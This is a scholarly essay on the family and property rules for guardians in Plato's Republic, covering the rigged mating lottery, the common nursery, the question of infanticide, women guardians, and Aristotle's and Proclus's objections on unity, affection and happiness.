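A guardian with no estate to leave can still want his son to have a command the boy hasn't earned, or a place among the guardians when he belongs among the farmers. The property rule doesn't address this ambition, so Plato adds the family rule. In Book V, Plato has Adeimantus complain that the proverb about friends is not enough, because there are many ways to share wives and children and Socrates has not said which he means (449c).

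Socrates proposes that no man and woman may live together privately, and that no parent may know their own child or any child their parent (457c–d). Glaucon doubts that this is possible or would do any good. Socrates asks to leave whether it is possible for later. He compares himself to lazy people out walking alone, who enjoy planning what they will do when a wish comes true and never ask how it could.

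### How the rulers arrange the unions

The rulers choose women whose natures are as close as possible to those of the male guardians. The men and women live, eat and exercise together, so Socrates expects them to want to sleep together. Glaucon agrees that love, rather than geometry, makes this necessary. But the rulers forbid casual sex, which Socrates calls unholy, and guardians of breeding age may sleep only with partners the rulers have assigned. Despite these restrictions, some Church Fathers denounced the scheme and Thomas De Quincey compared it to a carnival of appetite, as Shorey mentions in his notes to Plato.

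Socrates models the assignments on animal breeding. Glaucon, who keeps hunting dogs and pedigree birds, agrees that he breeds from the best of them in their prime because the stock would otherwise get worse. Socrates concludes that the best men should sleep with the best women as often as possible and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible, and that the city should rear only the children of the best.

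The unions take place at festivals, with sacrifices and specially written hymns. The rulers decide how many couples to join, allowing for war and disease, to keep the population roughly stable. Socrates says nothing about couples staying together afterwards, and the ban on private households rules it out.

The rulers hide the selection by secretly rigging a lottery, so that an inferior man "will blame chance rather than the rulers" (Plato 460a, trans. Reeve). Socrates defends such lies as a kind of medicine. He says an ordinary doctor is good enough for patients who need only a diet, but prescribing drugs takes a bolder doctor.

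Young men who distinguish themselves in war or elsewhere get more chances to sleep with the women as a reward. Socrates calls this reward a good pretext for having such men father as many children as possible, so the guardians are not told its full purpose.

### Nurseries and age limits

Officials of either sex collect the babies at birth. They take the children of good parents to a nursery in a separate part of the city. Socrates' word for this nursery is one used for a pen where farmers raise young animals. The nurses bring the mothers in when their breasts are full and use "every device" to stop any of them from recognising her own baby. Aristotle later objected that family resemblances would reveal the parentage of some of the children. Wet nurses help when the mothers have too little milk, and the staff take over the sleepless nights. Glaucon remarks that this makes motherhood easy.

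Women may bear children for the city between the ages of 20 and 40. Socrates gives men thirty years to father them, from the time they pass their peak as runners until they are 55, so they must start at about 25. A man who fathers a child outside these limits, or with a woman the rulers have not assigned to him, commits an offence against religion and justice. His child will be born without the prayers that the whole city offers at the festivals.

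Guardians past the breeding age may sleep with anyone they like except their direct ancestors and descendants. They must do their best to prevent any pregnancy from reaching birth. If a child is born anyway, they must dispose of it on the understanding that the city will not rear it.

### Does Plato mean infanticide?

Socrates says the officials will hide the children of inferior parents, and any deformed children of better ones, in a secret place (460c). Shorey notes that opinions differ on whether this is a euphemism for exposure, the practice of abandoning a newborn. Reeve reads it as exposure, and says the Greeks commonly used the practice for birth control.

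The surrounding passages support Reeve. Socrates has just said that the city should not rear the children of the worst guardians, and he later says the same about children whose parents are too old. Plutarch reports that the Spartans exposed weak infants, and Aristotle would not have let parents raise deformed ones. Plato's first readers would probably have found the proposal much less shocking than the abolition of marriage.

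Some scholars, however, have suggested a milder reading based on two other passages, in which "not reared" means only "not reared as guardians". In Book III, the rulers demote an unfit guardian's child to the producers rather than killing it. In the *Timaeus* (19a), a later dialogue that opens with a summary of a very similar city, Socrates recalls that the children of the bad were to be distributed secretly among the other citizens.

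This is hard to believe of children conceived after the age limit, since Socrates would rather they were never born. It is more plausible for the healthy children of inferior guardians, whom the rulers might send to farmers' families, because an official who exposes a baby on account of its parents will never learn whether it had gold in its soul. For deformed babies, Plato more likely means exposure, since that was the usual Greek practice.

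### Who counts as family after a festival of 100 couples

Glaucon asks how guardians who don't know their own parents or children will avoid sleeping with them. Socrates answers that they will go by birth dates (461d–e). A man will call every child born in the seventh or tenth month after he became a bridegroom his son or daughter, and those children will all call him father.

If 100 couples take part in a festival and the nursery accepts 60 babies from it, with no twins, each of the 100 men has 60 official children and each baby has 100 official fathers. Only 60 of these 6,000 pairs of father and child are biological. At least 40 of the men have no biological child among the 60, but they are still official fathers to all of them. Socrates does not spell out the rule for women, but presumably each baby also has 100 official mothers. When the 60 grow up and have children, all 200 guardians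 will call those children their grandchildren.

The months are lunar, about 29.5 days each. If the count starts on the wedding day, the tenth month begins after about 266 days, roughly the length of a pregnancy from conception. On a strict reading, many healthy babies would be born a few days too early to have an official father. Reeve reads the rule as covering a period of roughly seven to nine calendar months, which avoids the problem.

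The rule for siblings is vaguer. Guardians call one another brother and sister if they were born in the period when their mothers and fathers were having children. If that period means a single festival, the 60 babies are siblings only of one another. But then a woman's two children, born when she was 22 and 26 to different fathers, would not count as siblings.

The Greek better fits a longer period, the whole time during which the parents were allowed to breed. A girl born after the festival might have 100 official fathers aged 25 to 55. The oldest have been eligible for thirty years, and the youngest will remain eligible for another thirty. Anyone born up to about thirty years before or after her is therefore her brother or sister. When she turns 20, the rulers can pair her with men between 25 and 55, and all of them except those over 50 are her brothers. Taken literally, the rule even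 makes her youngest official fathers her brothers.

A ban on unions between siblings would leave this woman with almost no partners, so Socrates allows such unions if the lottery produces the match and the oracle at Delphi approves. Since the rulers control the lottery, they effectively decide which "brothers" and "sisters" to propose. They can avoid matching real siblings only if they know who those siblings are.

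### Which steps prevent favouritism?

Plato wants the family rule to serve several purposes. Socrates' main defence of it, in the pages after 461e, is that guardians who share their pleasures and pains will be united. Annas, in *Plato's Republic and Feminism*, accordingly regards selective breeding as secondary to unity. But many of the detailed provisions serve breeding, and most of these do little to stop a guardian from favouring his own child.

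| Step | What it mainly does | Does preventing favouritism require it? |
|---|---|---|
| No private households | Stops guardians from forming separate families | Yes |
| Festivals for many couples | Lets the rulers control partners and numbers | Not strictly, but children of the same age are harder to tell apart |
| Rigged lottery | Hides the selection from those who lose by it | No |
| Extra unions as prizes | Rewards courage and gives the brave more children | No |
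| Age limits | Keeps breeding to people in their prime | No |
| Common nursery | Hides which child belongs to whom | Yes |
| Rejection of some newborns | Keeps up the quality of the stock | No |
| Kinship names | Give guardians a reason to treat one another as relatives | No |

The common nursery matters because guardians, though they have no property to leave their children, could still pass on their rank. A ruler deciding whether to demote his own son may persuade himself that the boy has silver in his soul when he has only brass. If the ruler doesn't know which boy is his, he has no reason to be more lenient with one than with another.

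If this were the rulers' only aim, they could manage without the deception. They could pair the guardians by an honest lottery, mix the babies in the nursery and keep no record of their parents. The losers would have no grievance against the rulers, because chance would have decided. The rigged lottery keeps the peace mainly by hiding a grievance that selective breeding creates.

### What the rulers know

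Selective breeding also works against the secrecy that prevents favouritism. Officials must know who the parents are, at least at birth, to decide which babies to keep, and somebody must remember or record this to avoid mating real brothers and sisters twenty years later.

Socrates says that only the rulers may know how the unions are arranged (459e). They know who slept with whom, and if they also ask the nursery which mother bore which child, they can work out nearly every father. In Book VII, guardians take their turn at governing from the age of 50 (540a), when a man may well have a son of 20. The rulers are therefore best placed to identify their own sons, and they also decide which young men to promote.

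A ruler can also abuse the lottery for reasons unrelated to his children. He can give a friend the partner the friend wants, or leave a critic without one for years and let the critic blame bad luck. A male ruler under 55 can also arrange his own unions. None of this requires money or land, so the property rule does not prevent it.

The other guardians can hardly catch a ruler who uses the mating lottery to reward his friends. They can notice a colleague's hidden gold because the storerooms are open, but Plato intends the lottery to be rigged, so proving that it was rigged would not prove that anyone was corrupt. Other rulers who knew the plan might notice that one of them kept rewarding his friends, but this check fails if they all do the same.

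The fraud would also be difficult to keep up. Suppose 200 men draw for 100 places at each festival, and the rulers secretly exclude the same 40 every time. In an honest lottery, a man would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten festivals in a row, so probably none of the 200 would. In the rigged lottery, 40 would, and they could compare results because the guardians eat together. The rulers could avert suspicion by letting inferior men win fairly often, but then they would breed from the guardians they wanted to exclude.

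Plato would reply that the rulers have passed a lifetime of tests and would lie only for the city's benefit. This may be true of good rulers, but Plato restricted the guardians' lives in case their education failed, and here the family rule works only if that education succeeded. Plato also doesn't expect the breeding programme to last. In Book VIII (546a–d), the city's decline begins when the rulers, though wise, miscalculate the right times for births.

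### Did the family rule require women guardians?

Before he turns to families, Socrates argues that women can be guardians. He considers the objection that different natures should have different jobs, and that men and women differ by nature. He replies that bald and long-haired men differ too, but nobody would ban one group from making shoes because the other does. Only differences relevant to the work matter, and he says the only difference anyone has shown between the sexes is that men beget children and women bear them (454c–e).

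Scholars disagree about how this proposal relates to the family rule. In *Philosopher Queens and Private Wives* (1977), Susan Moller Okin argued that abolishing the private family implies admitting women to the ruling class. This is a natural thought, since women with no household to run need some other place in the city. *Plato on Female Emancipation and the Traditional Family* (1978) replies that women's shared work instead implies the end of the family. Female guardians who also had to run private homes would have two jobs. Socrates introduces the family rule after the proposal about women, and in Shorey's translation he calls it the "sequel" to what came before. Reeve's translation says only that the two laws are consistent, which is a much weaker claim.

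Annas, writing a year before Okin, treats abolishing the family and making women guardians as independent proposals. She says Plato's reasons for abolishing the family are better breeding and greater unity, and that both would hold even if the women were subordinate. She is right about the logic, because a city ruled only by men could still hold festivals and hide the children's parentage. But women kept outside the guardian class might have fathers and brothers among the producers and want favours for them. Raising women as guardians, under the same rules as the men, would remove most of those ties.

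The larger disagreement is about whether Plato was trying to help women. According to *Did Plato invent women's lib?* (Jones, 2026), he could be said to have invented it. Annas argues that he was not a feminist, because he defends his proposals only by their benefit to the city. He never says that Athenian women were unhappy at home or that their exclusion was unjust. He treats even the end of housekeeping money only as a relief to the men who had to find it. His proposals would not help a potter's wife who wanted to make pots, and Annas thinks he would have to compel a gifted woman who did not want to be a guardian.

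She also finds a gap in Socrates' argument. He claims that men surpass women in nearly everything, which would show that no civic job belongs specially to women but leaves open whether some belong specially to men. An opponent could use the claim to argue that the most demanding jobs do. Singpurwalla, in *Plato on Women and the Private Family*, points out a related tension. Socrates must think that women can be virtuous, since rulers have to be, yet many of his remarks imply that women as a group fail to control their desires and emotions.

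Annas's account of Plato's motives is more convincing than Okin's. But Okin's claim could still be partly true, because ending private households might open public work to women even if Plato proposed this for the city's sake.

Annas also argues that history counts against Plato's belief that weakening families strengthens loyalty to the state. Stalin's government made divorce difficult and raised the status of motherhood, and the Nazis passed laws to strengthen the family. These examples show that authoritarian rulers found families useful for controlling a population. But Plato left the families of the general population alone, and the examples don't show whether officials are more honest without children of their own to promote.

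## Whether everyone can say "mine" of the same child

Hiding parentage might stop a guardian from promoting his own son. Socrates argues at 462a–465b that the family rule will also make the guardians share one another's joys and griefs, and that this sharing is the greatest good a city can have. Aristotle replies in chapters 2 to 4 of *Politics* II that the rule would have the opposite effect.

### The hurt finger

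Plato has Socrates start from the premise that nothing is better for a city than whatever binds it together. Socrates says that shared pleasure and pain do this. A city is united when all its citizens rejoice and grieve at the same births and deaths, and divided when the same event delights some and crushes others. People's feelings differ mainly because they don't say "mine" and "not mine" of the same things. A man is sorry when his neighbour's son dies, but he doesn't grieve as he would for his own. The best city is therefore the one in which the most people use these words of the same things in the same way.

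Socrates compares such a city to a human body. When someone hurts a finger, the whole person feels it, and we say that the man has a pain in his finger. A well-governed city will likewise treat whatever happens to one citizen as happening to itself.

Socrates then looks for these feelings in the city he has described. In most other cities, he says, the people call their rulers masters, and the rulers call the people slaves. Here the producers will call the guardians saviours and helpers, and the guardians will call the producers their paymasters and supporters. Among themselves the guardians will use family names, because every colleague will count as a parent, a child, a brother or sister, or some more distant relative. Socrates admits that it would be absurd to use these names without acting on them, so the guardians must look after and obey the people they call father and mother, and everyone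 around the children will teach them this from birth. Shorey notes that Plato may be anticipating Aristotle's objections here.

The argument has a gap apart from Aristotle's objections. Socrates begins by wanting all the citizens to share the same griefs, but he has only the guardians call one another by kinship terms such as "father" and "brother". When a farmer's son dies, no guardian has lost anyone he calls his own. Socrates adds that if the guardians never quarrel among themselves, the other citizens will not rebel against them or fight one another (465b). Even if this is true, it would keep the city at peace without making all its citizens share in one another's grief.

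### Removing family loyalties and extending them

Müller points out that Socrates wants the family rule both to remove the blood ties that pull people's loyalty away from the city towards a few relatives, and to extend to everyone the strong affection that holds a family together.

Suppose a commander must send one of two young soldiers on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one of them is his son. In an ordinary city he would be tempted to send the other. If he doesn't know that one of them is his son, this temptation disappears, even if he cares little about either. If his family feeling extended to both, he would love them as sons and mourn whichever one died.

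Plato could succeed in removing family loyalties without spreading them more widely. The city can remove the commander's old loyalty just by keeping him from knowing who his family are and from forming an equally strong tie to somebody else. But to extend that loyalty, it has to make him feel something for hundreds of people, most of whom he hardly knows.

Socrates doesn't separate the aim of removing private loyalties from the aim of extending feeling across the city. At 464c–d he says that the rules about property and families stop the guardians from tearing the city apart, each dragging what he can get into his own house, with his own wife and children and his own pleasures and pains. This is an argument for removing loyalties, whereas the hurt finger is an example of extended feeling. A body whose parts were all equally numb would also have no divisions, but it would be a poor model for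 a city because its parts would share no feeling.

### Can a city have too much unity?

Aristotle first attacks the premise that more unity is always better. A household is more of a unit than a city, he says, and a single person more than a household. A city that kept becoming more unified would turn into a household and then an individual, and would no longer be a city. Since the good of a thing preserves it, this much unity cannot be a city's greatest good.

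Aristotle also argues against excessive unity on the grounds that a city needs different kinds of people with different things to offer one another. A military alliance, by contrast, benefits from numbers alone, as a heavier weight outweighs a lighter one. He adds that a city is more self-sufficient than a household, and a household more so than one person, so anyone who values self-sufficiency should prefer the less unified group. In chapter 5 he compares excessive unity to a harmony reduced to unison.

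Plato can reply that his city already consists of different kinds of people, each with one job. Socrates asks the citizens to feel alike about what happens to the city, which doesn't require them to be alike. The comparison with the body supports this reply, since a finger and an eye do different work. Müller also notes that Aristotle later calls a city a community of similar people (1328a35), though Müller thinks the apparent contradiction can be explained away.

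Proclus, who headed the Platonic school at Athens in the fifth century AD, wrote a more elaborate reply in the last of his seventeen essays on the *Republic*. Abbate (2017), in *La Repubblica di Platone nell'esegesi simbolica, e metafisico-teologica di Proclo*, explains that the reply distinguishes two kinds of unity. Each part of a body is a single thing, and Proclus calls this unity "material" because the parts are the body's material. The body as a whole has a "final" unity, which holds the parts together and is the end they serve. Proclus agrees with Aristotle that a city would perish if it became a single indivisible thing, but he argues that Plato wanted final unity, which brings many parts into order without abolishing them.

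Proclus answers the argument about self-sufficiency in the same way. He says Aristotle thinks of a unit as a part, and a part is incomplete. Proclus holds that a well-ordered whole is more complete than its parts, so a city is both more unified and more self-sufficient than any one citizen.

The distinction refutes the argument that unity would turn the city into a man. But the rest of Proclus's reply assumes a lot. He identifies the Good with the One, his first principle of everything, so he can hardly ask whether a city might have too much unity. His claim that a city is more unified than a person also fits badly with Socrates' comparison, which takes the person as the model. And Proclus holds, according to Abbate, that sharing families and property gives everyone, as far as possible, one and the same life, which is close to what alarmed Aristotle.

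In *Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic*, Mayhew argues that Aristotle does not regard citizens as mere parts of a city, and this is a fair objection to Socrates' comparison of the city to a body with a hurt finger. A surgeon who removes a finger to save the hand does the finger no wrong, because it has no life of its own, whereas a guardian has a life that can go well or badly for him. Aristotle accepts that households and cities both need unity "in some respects only", and he would create it through education. The remaining dispute is over which feelings the citizens should share. They can all care about the same wars and harvests without giving up their separate lives, but Socrates also wants every guardian to feel like a relative of every other.

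### Two meanings of "all"

Aristotle next supposes that the greatest possible unity would be a good thing and asks whether the family rule would produce it. Socrates relies on all the guardians saying "mine" of the same child, and Aristotle objects that "all" is ambiguous. "All ten men ate dinner" means that each of them ate. "All ten men lifted the beam" can be true even if none of them could have lifted it alone. Applied to a child, the two readings are:

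- **Each separately:** for every guardian *g*, *g* can say "this is my child".
- **All together:** the guardians as a group can say "this is our child".

The group's claim can be true when the separate claims are false, just as ten partners can own a ship although none of them can say that the ship is his. Socrates' reasoning then looks roughly like this:

1. Under the family rule, every child belongs to all the guardians.
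2. So every guardian calls every child "mine".
3. People share the joys and griefs of a child they call "mine".
4. So every guardian shares the joys and griefs of every child.

Aristotle thinks "mine" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. Since the children are common, step 2 follows only if "mine" means "one of ours". But step 3 is plausible because of what we know about parents, who mean "my own". Aristotle says it might be a fine thing if each guardian could say "mine" as a parent does, but that this is impracticable. The collective sense, he says, does nothing for harmony. Müller assigns each verdict to the other sense, which is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's text. Müller also raises a plausible worry, that guardians who each claimed a child as their own would argue about whose it was.

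Plato has a better answer than Aristotle allows. Under the birth-date rule, a man calls particular boys his sons and calls other guardians his brothers or grandchildren. The guardians therefore don't all say "my son" of the same boy, but each of them can say that the boy is a relative. "Mine" also doesn't require a blood tie. An adoptive father is not pretending when he says "my son", although he knows that another man fathered the boy. The guardians could likewise mean what they say while knowing that they can't all be the boy's parents.

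But an adoptive father usually comes to feel like a father by living with the child for years, which the guardians never do. Müller contrasts "my fellow citizen", "my town" and "my son", which express very different attachments, and his examples suggest an easier model for Plato. Any number of people can say "my town" sincerely, and nobody's attachment weakens when a newcomer says it too. Guardians could easily come to say "my city" in this way, but to reach step 4, Plato needs them to have the feeling that goes with "my son".

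### Who looks after a child with a thousand fathers?

Aristotle argues that people take the least care of whatever they share with the most others. They think mainly of their own things, and they neglect a duty when they expect someone else to do it, which is why a large household staff may serve worse than a small one. In Plato's city, he says, each citizen will have a thousand sons, but none will be his in particular, so all the fathers will neglect them.

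Aristotle probably has the whole army in mind, since he later gives the number of warriors in the *Republic* as 1,000. Under the birth-date rule, one man would have fewer than 1,000 sons. But a man who took part in ten festivals that each produced 60 babies could still have 600 official children, about 300 of them boys.

Some invented figures show why Aristotle's worry is reasonable. Suppose an ordinary father fails to help his son 5 per cent of the times the boy is in trouble. Suppose the boy instead has 1,000 fathers, each a thousandth as likely to help as the ordinary father because he expects the others to. If they decide independently, nobody will help the boy about 39 per cent of the time, while at other times two or three men will turn up when one would have been enough. To do as well as the single father, each of the thousand would have to be about three times as likely to help as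 that.

Plato mostly avoids the problem of fathers leaving the children to one another by appointing nurses to care for them. A nurse assigned six infants can't assume that somebody else is watching them. This answers the charge that the children would go hungry or unsupervised, but it doesn't show that anyone would love them. Communities with shared nurseries are a better guide than argument to how much that matters. The nurses may also grow fond of the children they raise and want them to succeed, but Plato doesn't let them choose the next rulers.

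Proclus relied on education instead, as far as Abbate can reconstruct his answer from a badly damaged part of the essay. Most people do neglect what is common, but Proclus seems to have thought that the city could train them out of it by teaching them to regard nothing as in their own interest if it differed from the city's good. This is a weaker reply than pointing to the nurses, because Socrates would not vouch for the guardians' education. A conscientious nurse will feed the babies even if the guardians remain as self-centred as Aristotle expects.

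### Watery affection

Aristotle's most important objection concerns affection rather than care. He says family feeling in Plato's city would be "watery", like a little sweet wine in a lot of water. He would rather be someone's real cousin than a son in Plato's sense. The so-called father would have no reason to care about the so-called son, because people care most about something when it is their own and the only one they have, and under the ban on families no child is either of these to anybody.

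The comparison with wine suggests that sharing children leaves less affection for each child, but this doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Suppose 1,000 fathers have one son each and spend 300 hours a year with him. If the sons become common and each man divides his time equally among them, every boy gets 18 minutes a year from each man, which still adds up to 300 hours. Aristotle therefore needs a further premise, such as that strong affection requires people to know each other well. No man will learn much about a boy in 18 minutes a year. He also has little reason to think that a particular boy is his son. If each man fathered one of the thousand, the chance is one in a thousand, and Aristotle points out that a guardian may not even know whether he had a child or whether it survived.

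His ethical works support the premise. Baracchi (2018) explains that for Aristotle the fullest kind of friendship takes a long time and a shared life, so a person can have very few such friends. People can feel goodwill towards anyone, even strangers, but those who merely wish someone well won't go to any trouble for that person. Trying to make 1,000 guardians love one another like close relatives would therefore probably produce only goodwill.

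In *Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic*, Mayhew defends Aristotle's stronger conclusion that diluted affection leads to disunity. This is less certain, because Aristotle also recognises concord, or agreement about practical and political matters, which he says lawgivers aim at above all. Guardians who have had the same education, eat at the same table and own no estates to fight over could have a lot of concord without feeling like fathers and sons toward one another.

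Baracchi gives a reason to doubt this. She reads Aristotle as holding that friendship among citizens grows out of the experience of close friendship between individuals. If so, rulers who had never been close to anyone might be poor at concord too. But Plato abolishes private families, not friendship, and guardians who train and fight together from childhood will probably make close friends.

Müller quotes Annas, who called Aristotle's critique "surprisingly crass and literal-minded", and Trevor Saunders, who wrote a commentary on these books and complained that its arguments "hardly go home". Aristotle does take the thousand sons too literally, and he ignores the nurses. But he is right about affection, because Socrates promises a feeling like a parent's and gives little reason to think that names and instruction can produce it.

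A defender of Plato might answer that Socrates is describing an ideal, and that he says his account succeeds whether or not anyone could found such a city (472e). Müller thinks this is why Aristotle goes on to argue that the scheme would defeat its own purpose even if people could adopt it. If sharing children makes affection watery, it would do so even in a perfectly established version of Plato's city.

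### Guessing from faces

Aristotle doubts that the guardians would stay ignorant of who their relatives are, because children look like their parents. He cites geographers' reports of a people in Upper Libya who share women and assign the children to fathers by likeness. He also mentions a mare from Pharsalus, in northern Greece, known for foals that resembled their parents.

The Libyans are not a close parallel, since they wanted to identify the fathers and Plato's officials would try to prevent this. Even so, this objection threatens Plato's attempt to remove family loyalties, which the argument about watery affection does not. Müller takes Aristotle to mean that parental feeling is part of human nature and that parents will seek out their own children regardless of the law. A guardian who is convinced that a boy is his son because they have similar noses will want to promote him, even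 if he is wrong.

Secrecy still weakens such favouritism. The guardian can't prove his claim, and another man may have noticed the same boy. Brothers, uncles and cousins are unlikely to form a faction around a relationship that only one man believes in. The rulers, however, can often work out who is really related to whom.

### Violence between unknown relatives

Aristotle says that assault and homicide are especially unholy when the victim is a close relative, and that they are more likely when people don't know they are related. A man who doesn't know that the man he killed was his father also can't perform the customary rites of atonement.

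Plato draws the opposite conclusion from the guardians' ignorance of who their relatives are. Socrates says at 465a–b that awe will keep a young guardian from striking an older man who may be his father. He will also be afraid to, because others will rush to help the victim as his sons, brothers or fathers.

Suppose a young guardian has 100 official fathers, including the real one. If he knew which man was his father, he would have a strong reason to spare that man and no such reason to spare the other 99. If he doesn't know, each of the 100 has a 1% chance of being his father. Killing one's father was a horrifying crime to the Greeks, so even a small chance might deter him from killing one of these men, but it would do little to deter him from shoving one. The family rule could therefore protect more people but each of them less, and neither philosopher gives evidence about which effect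 would be larger.

Socrates doesn't rely on kinship alone to prevent violence. Every older guardian has the authority to discipline the younger ones. Men of the same age may settle their quarrels with their fists, which encourages them to keep fit and makes them less likely to take their quarrels further. Bystanders would probably step in as well, whatever they called the victim, since soldiers who live together have good reason to stop fights. The problem of atonement is easier to solve, because the city could require anyone who killed a guardian to perform the rites for killing a relative.

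Aristotle has a better case when he turns to love affairs between men. He finds it strange that Socrates forbids male lovers only intercourse, on the ground that the pleasure is too violent, and permits other intimacies that might take place between a father and son or between two brothers. Socrates' position is harder to defend because later in Book V he lets the winner of the prize for bravery kiss anyone he likes, male or female, for the rest of the campaign. Nobody may refuse (468b–c), and Socrates makes no exception for relatives.

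### Children who change class

The rulers must sometimes move a child from one class to another. Aristotle objects that the people who hand over and receive the child will know who it is. He adds that those who are moved will no longer call the members of their old class brothers or fathers, and so will hesitate less to harm them.

Plato can answer this fairly well for a guardian's child who goes to live among the farmers. The officials know about the move, but the parents need not know about it, and they never knew which child was theirs.

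A producer's child who becomes a guardian is a much greater difficulty. The producers keep their own families, so a potter knows his son and will notice when the rulers take him away. If they wait until the boy has shown that he has gold in his soul, he will remember his parents too. He will then govern a city that includes his father, and perhaps his brothers and a family workshop. Aristotle doesn't mention this consequence, but it is more damaging to Plato than the ones he does draw, because the family rule cannot remove a loyalty that the boy acquired before it applied to him. There may be few such guardians, since Socrates expects most children to take after their parents.

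### A rule better suited to subjects

Aristotle remarks that Socrates' proposal to share wives and children would suit the farmers better than the guardians. It would weaken the farmers' ties to one another, and people with weak ties are more obedient and less likely to rebel, as rulers want their subjects to be.

If Aristotle is right that sharing children weakens the ties between parent and child, the guardians may fight less well. Plato has Socrates propose taking the children to watch battles, partly because, he says, every creature fights better in front of its young (467a–b). This is plausible for parents who can see their own child watching, but less so for soldiers who see several hundred children and feel only goodwill towards them.

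But weaker ties would also make it harder for the guardians to conspire against the other citizens, and that was the danger Plato most wanted to prevent. Guardians who really felt like one family might protect a member who had robbed a farmer, as relatives often do, so the farmer may be better off if the guardians are merely colleagues.

### Which mechanism survives

Plato's attempt to extend family feeling to all the guardians fails. He can make them call one another by family terms, and he can probably get them to treat their elders with respect, but he has no way to give them a parent's love for hundreds of children they didn't raise.

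Plato's attempt to remove rival loyalties does better, and Aristotle's argument supports it. If a guardian's affection for each of his official sons is as watery as Aristotle says, he has little reason to bend the rules for any of them. The method won't work on rulers who know the true parentage or on guardians who grew up in a producer's family, and it will work imperfectly on men who take a resemblance as a sign of kinship. For most other guardians, it would remove a common reason to abuse power.

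Not knowing which children are their own would not give the guardians a reason to use power well. A commander who doesn't know which soldier is his son may choose between the two fairly because he cares about the city, or carelessly because neither of them matters to him. Socrates expected the guardians to have that reason because they would feel like one large family. Without those feelings, Plato has to rely on the guardians' education and on whatever else they still want for themselves.

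## Motives the rules leave in place: happiness, honour and permanent power

A guardian without property or family may still think that other people live better than he does. He may also want honour, a share in ruling, or more for the guardians as a group. Plato recognised most of these motives, but his answers to them work better for the elderly rulers than for the soldiers.

### Adeimantus's complaint

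Adeimantus interrupts Socrates just after he describes the property rule (419a). He asks how Socrates would answer someone who objected that he was not making the guardians very happy, and that they had only themselves to blame. On this objection, the city really belongs to the guardians, but they get none of the enjoyment from it that ordinary owners get from their land and houses.

The complaint matters because the guardians are armed and can take what they think they are missing. Even a guardian who isn't unusually greedy has a reason to break the property rule if he becomes convinced that landowners are happier than he is, and a stronger one if he suspects that his colleagues agree.

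Socrates answers that he wouldn't be surprised if the guardians were the happiest people of all, but that he is trying to make the whole city happy rather than one class. He imagines a man painting a statue, as the Greeks did, and a critic who complains that the eyes, as the most beautiful part, should be purple, not black. The painter would reply that purple eyes would no longer look like eyes, and that he has to give each part the colour that makes the whole statue beautiful. Likewise, Socrates won't give the guardians a happiness that would make them "anything but guardians".

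Socrates says he could spoil the other classes too. He could dress the farmers in robes and gold and tell them to work when they felt like it, or let the potters lie drinking by the fire with a wheel beside them in case they wanted to make a pot. But then they would no longer be farmers and potters.

Socrates' comparison of the guardians to a statue's eyes is a good answer to anyone who thinks they deserve luxury. But it doesn't help much with a discontented guardian, because he, unlike a statue's eyes, may care a great deal about how he lives.

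### Can a city be happy if its guardians are not?

Aristotle repeats the complaint in a sharper form (1264b15–24). He says that Socrates deprives the guardians of happiness and yet claims that the lawgiver should make the whole city happy. Aristotle replies that a whole cannot be happy unless all, most or some of its parts are. Happiness is unlike evenness in this respect, since eight is even although it is the sum of two odd numbers, three and five. He asks who in the city would be happy if the guardians were not, and says that the craftsmen surely would not be.

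Aristotle is unfair to Socrates, who never says that the guardians will be unhappy. Shorey, in his notes to Plato, adds that Aristotle later uses Plato's answer himself. Aristotle also dismisses the craftsmen too quickly. The producers have land, money and families, and he admits that they are the majority. Suppose the city has 1,000 guardians and 19,000 producers. If the producers are happy, 95 per cent of the citizens are happy, and the city passes Aristotle's own test even if the guardians are miserable. He avoids this result only by assuming that craftsmen cannot be happy.

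Aristotle's claim that a city's happiness depends on that of its citizens is harder to dismiss, and scholars disagree about whether Plato would have accepted it. Scott's *Contemplation and Civic Happiness in Plato and Aristotle* (2024) traces the modern dispute. The philosopher Karl Popper, who attacked Plato in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), thought the statue showed that Plato regarded the city as a higher being with a good of its own. The Plato scholar Gregory Vlastos replied that Socrates is only contrasting the happiness of one class with that of everybody, and that a city's happiness is therefore the sum of its citizens' happiness.

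Vlastos relied on the passage about the potters on their couches, where Socrates imagines making every class happy in this way "so that indeed the whole city might be happy". Vlastos inferred that if the feasting did make all the citizens happy, the city would be happy too. Scott objects that the Greek clause expresses a purpose, not a result. Socrates is describing what somebody would be trying to achieve by the feasting, which leaves open whether happy citizens are enough to make a happy city.

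They also disagree about the end of the speech (421c). In the usual translation, Socrates says that once the city is in good order we must leave it to nature to give each class its share of happiness. Scott argues that the grammar doesn't allow this, and that Socrates says we should set aside the question of how nature does so. If the city's happiness were the sum of its parts' happiness, Socrates could hardly set that question aside, because he would need the answer to know whether the city was happy. Scott concludes that Plato identifies a city's happiness with its unity. He finds support in Socrates' later statements that nothing is better for a city than what binds it together (462a–b), and that the law aims to bind the city together rather than to make one class do especially well (519e–520a).

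If Scott is right, Aristotle has assumed the point in dispute, since unity, like evenness, can belong to a whole without belonging to its parts. A crew can be united although no single sailor is. Aristotle could fairly answer that unity must then be something other than happiness, because it would be strange to call a city happy if everybody in it did his job and was wretched. Scott doesn't think Plato wanted such a city. He points out that Socrates returns to the guardians' own happiness in Book V, which he would not have done if he were indifferent to it.

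Socrates also has a practical reason to return to the guardians' happiness. Discontented guardians are unlikely to stay united for long, so he needs them to be content even if their contentment is not part of the city's happiness.

### Better than an Olympic victory

Socrates says (465d–466c) that the guardians will live more happily than Olympic winners, who received great honour and often free meals for life from their home cities. He argues that the guardians' victory is finer because it saves the whole city, and that their public support is more complete because it extends to their children. The city honours them while they live and gives them a worthy burial. They are also free of debts and household worries. Socrates therefore sees no need to compare their life with that of cobblers and farmers.

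The comparison with Olympic winners makes the guardians' life seem slightly better than it is. An Olympic winner ate at public expense but kept his own house and land. He also stood out among his neighbours, whereas a guardian lives among perhaps a thousand people who get the same support. Freedom from debt is a benefit, but a guardian who has never had a household may not appreciate it.

Socrates then warns that a guardian might grow dissatisfied with this moderate and secure life. Some "senseless and childish opinion about happiness" might drive him to use his power to take everything in the city for himself. He would then learn that Hesiod was wise to say that the half is more than the whole. Glaucon replies that such a man will keep to the guardians' way of life if he takes Glaucon's advice.

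Socrates' warning is an admission that a guardian who has grown up under both rules can still want the whole city, because neither rule prevents a false belief about happiness. The only way Socrates describes to stop this guardian is good advice, and a proverb about the half and the whole won't persuade someone who agrees with Thrasymachus that more is always better.

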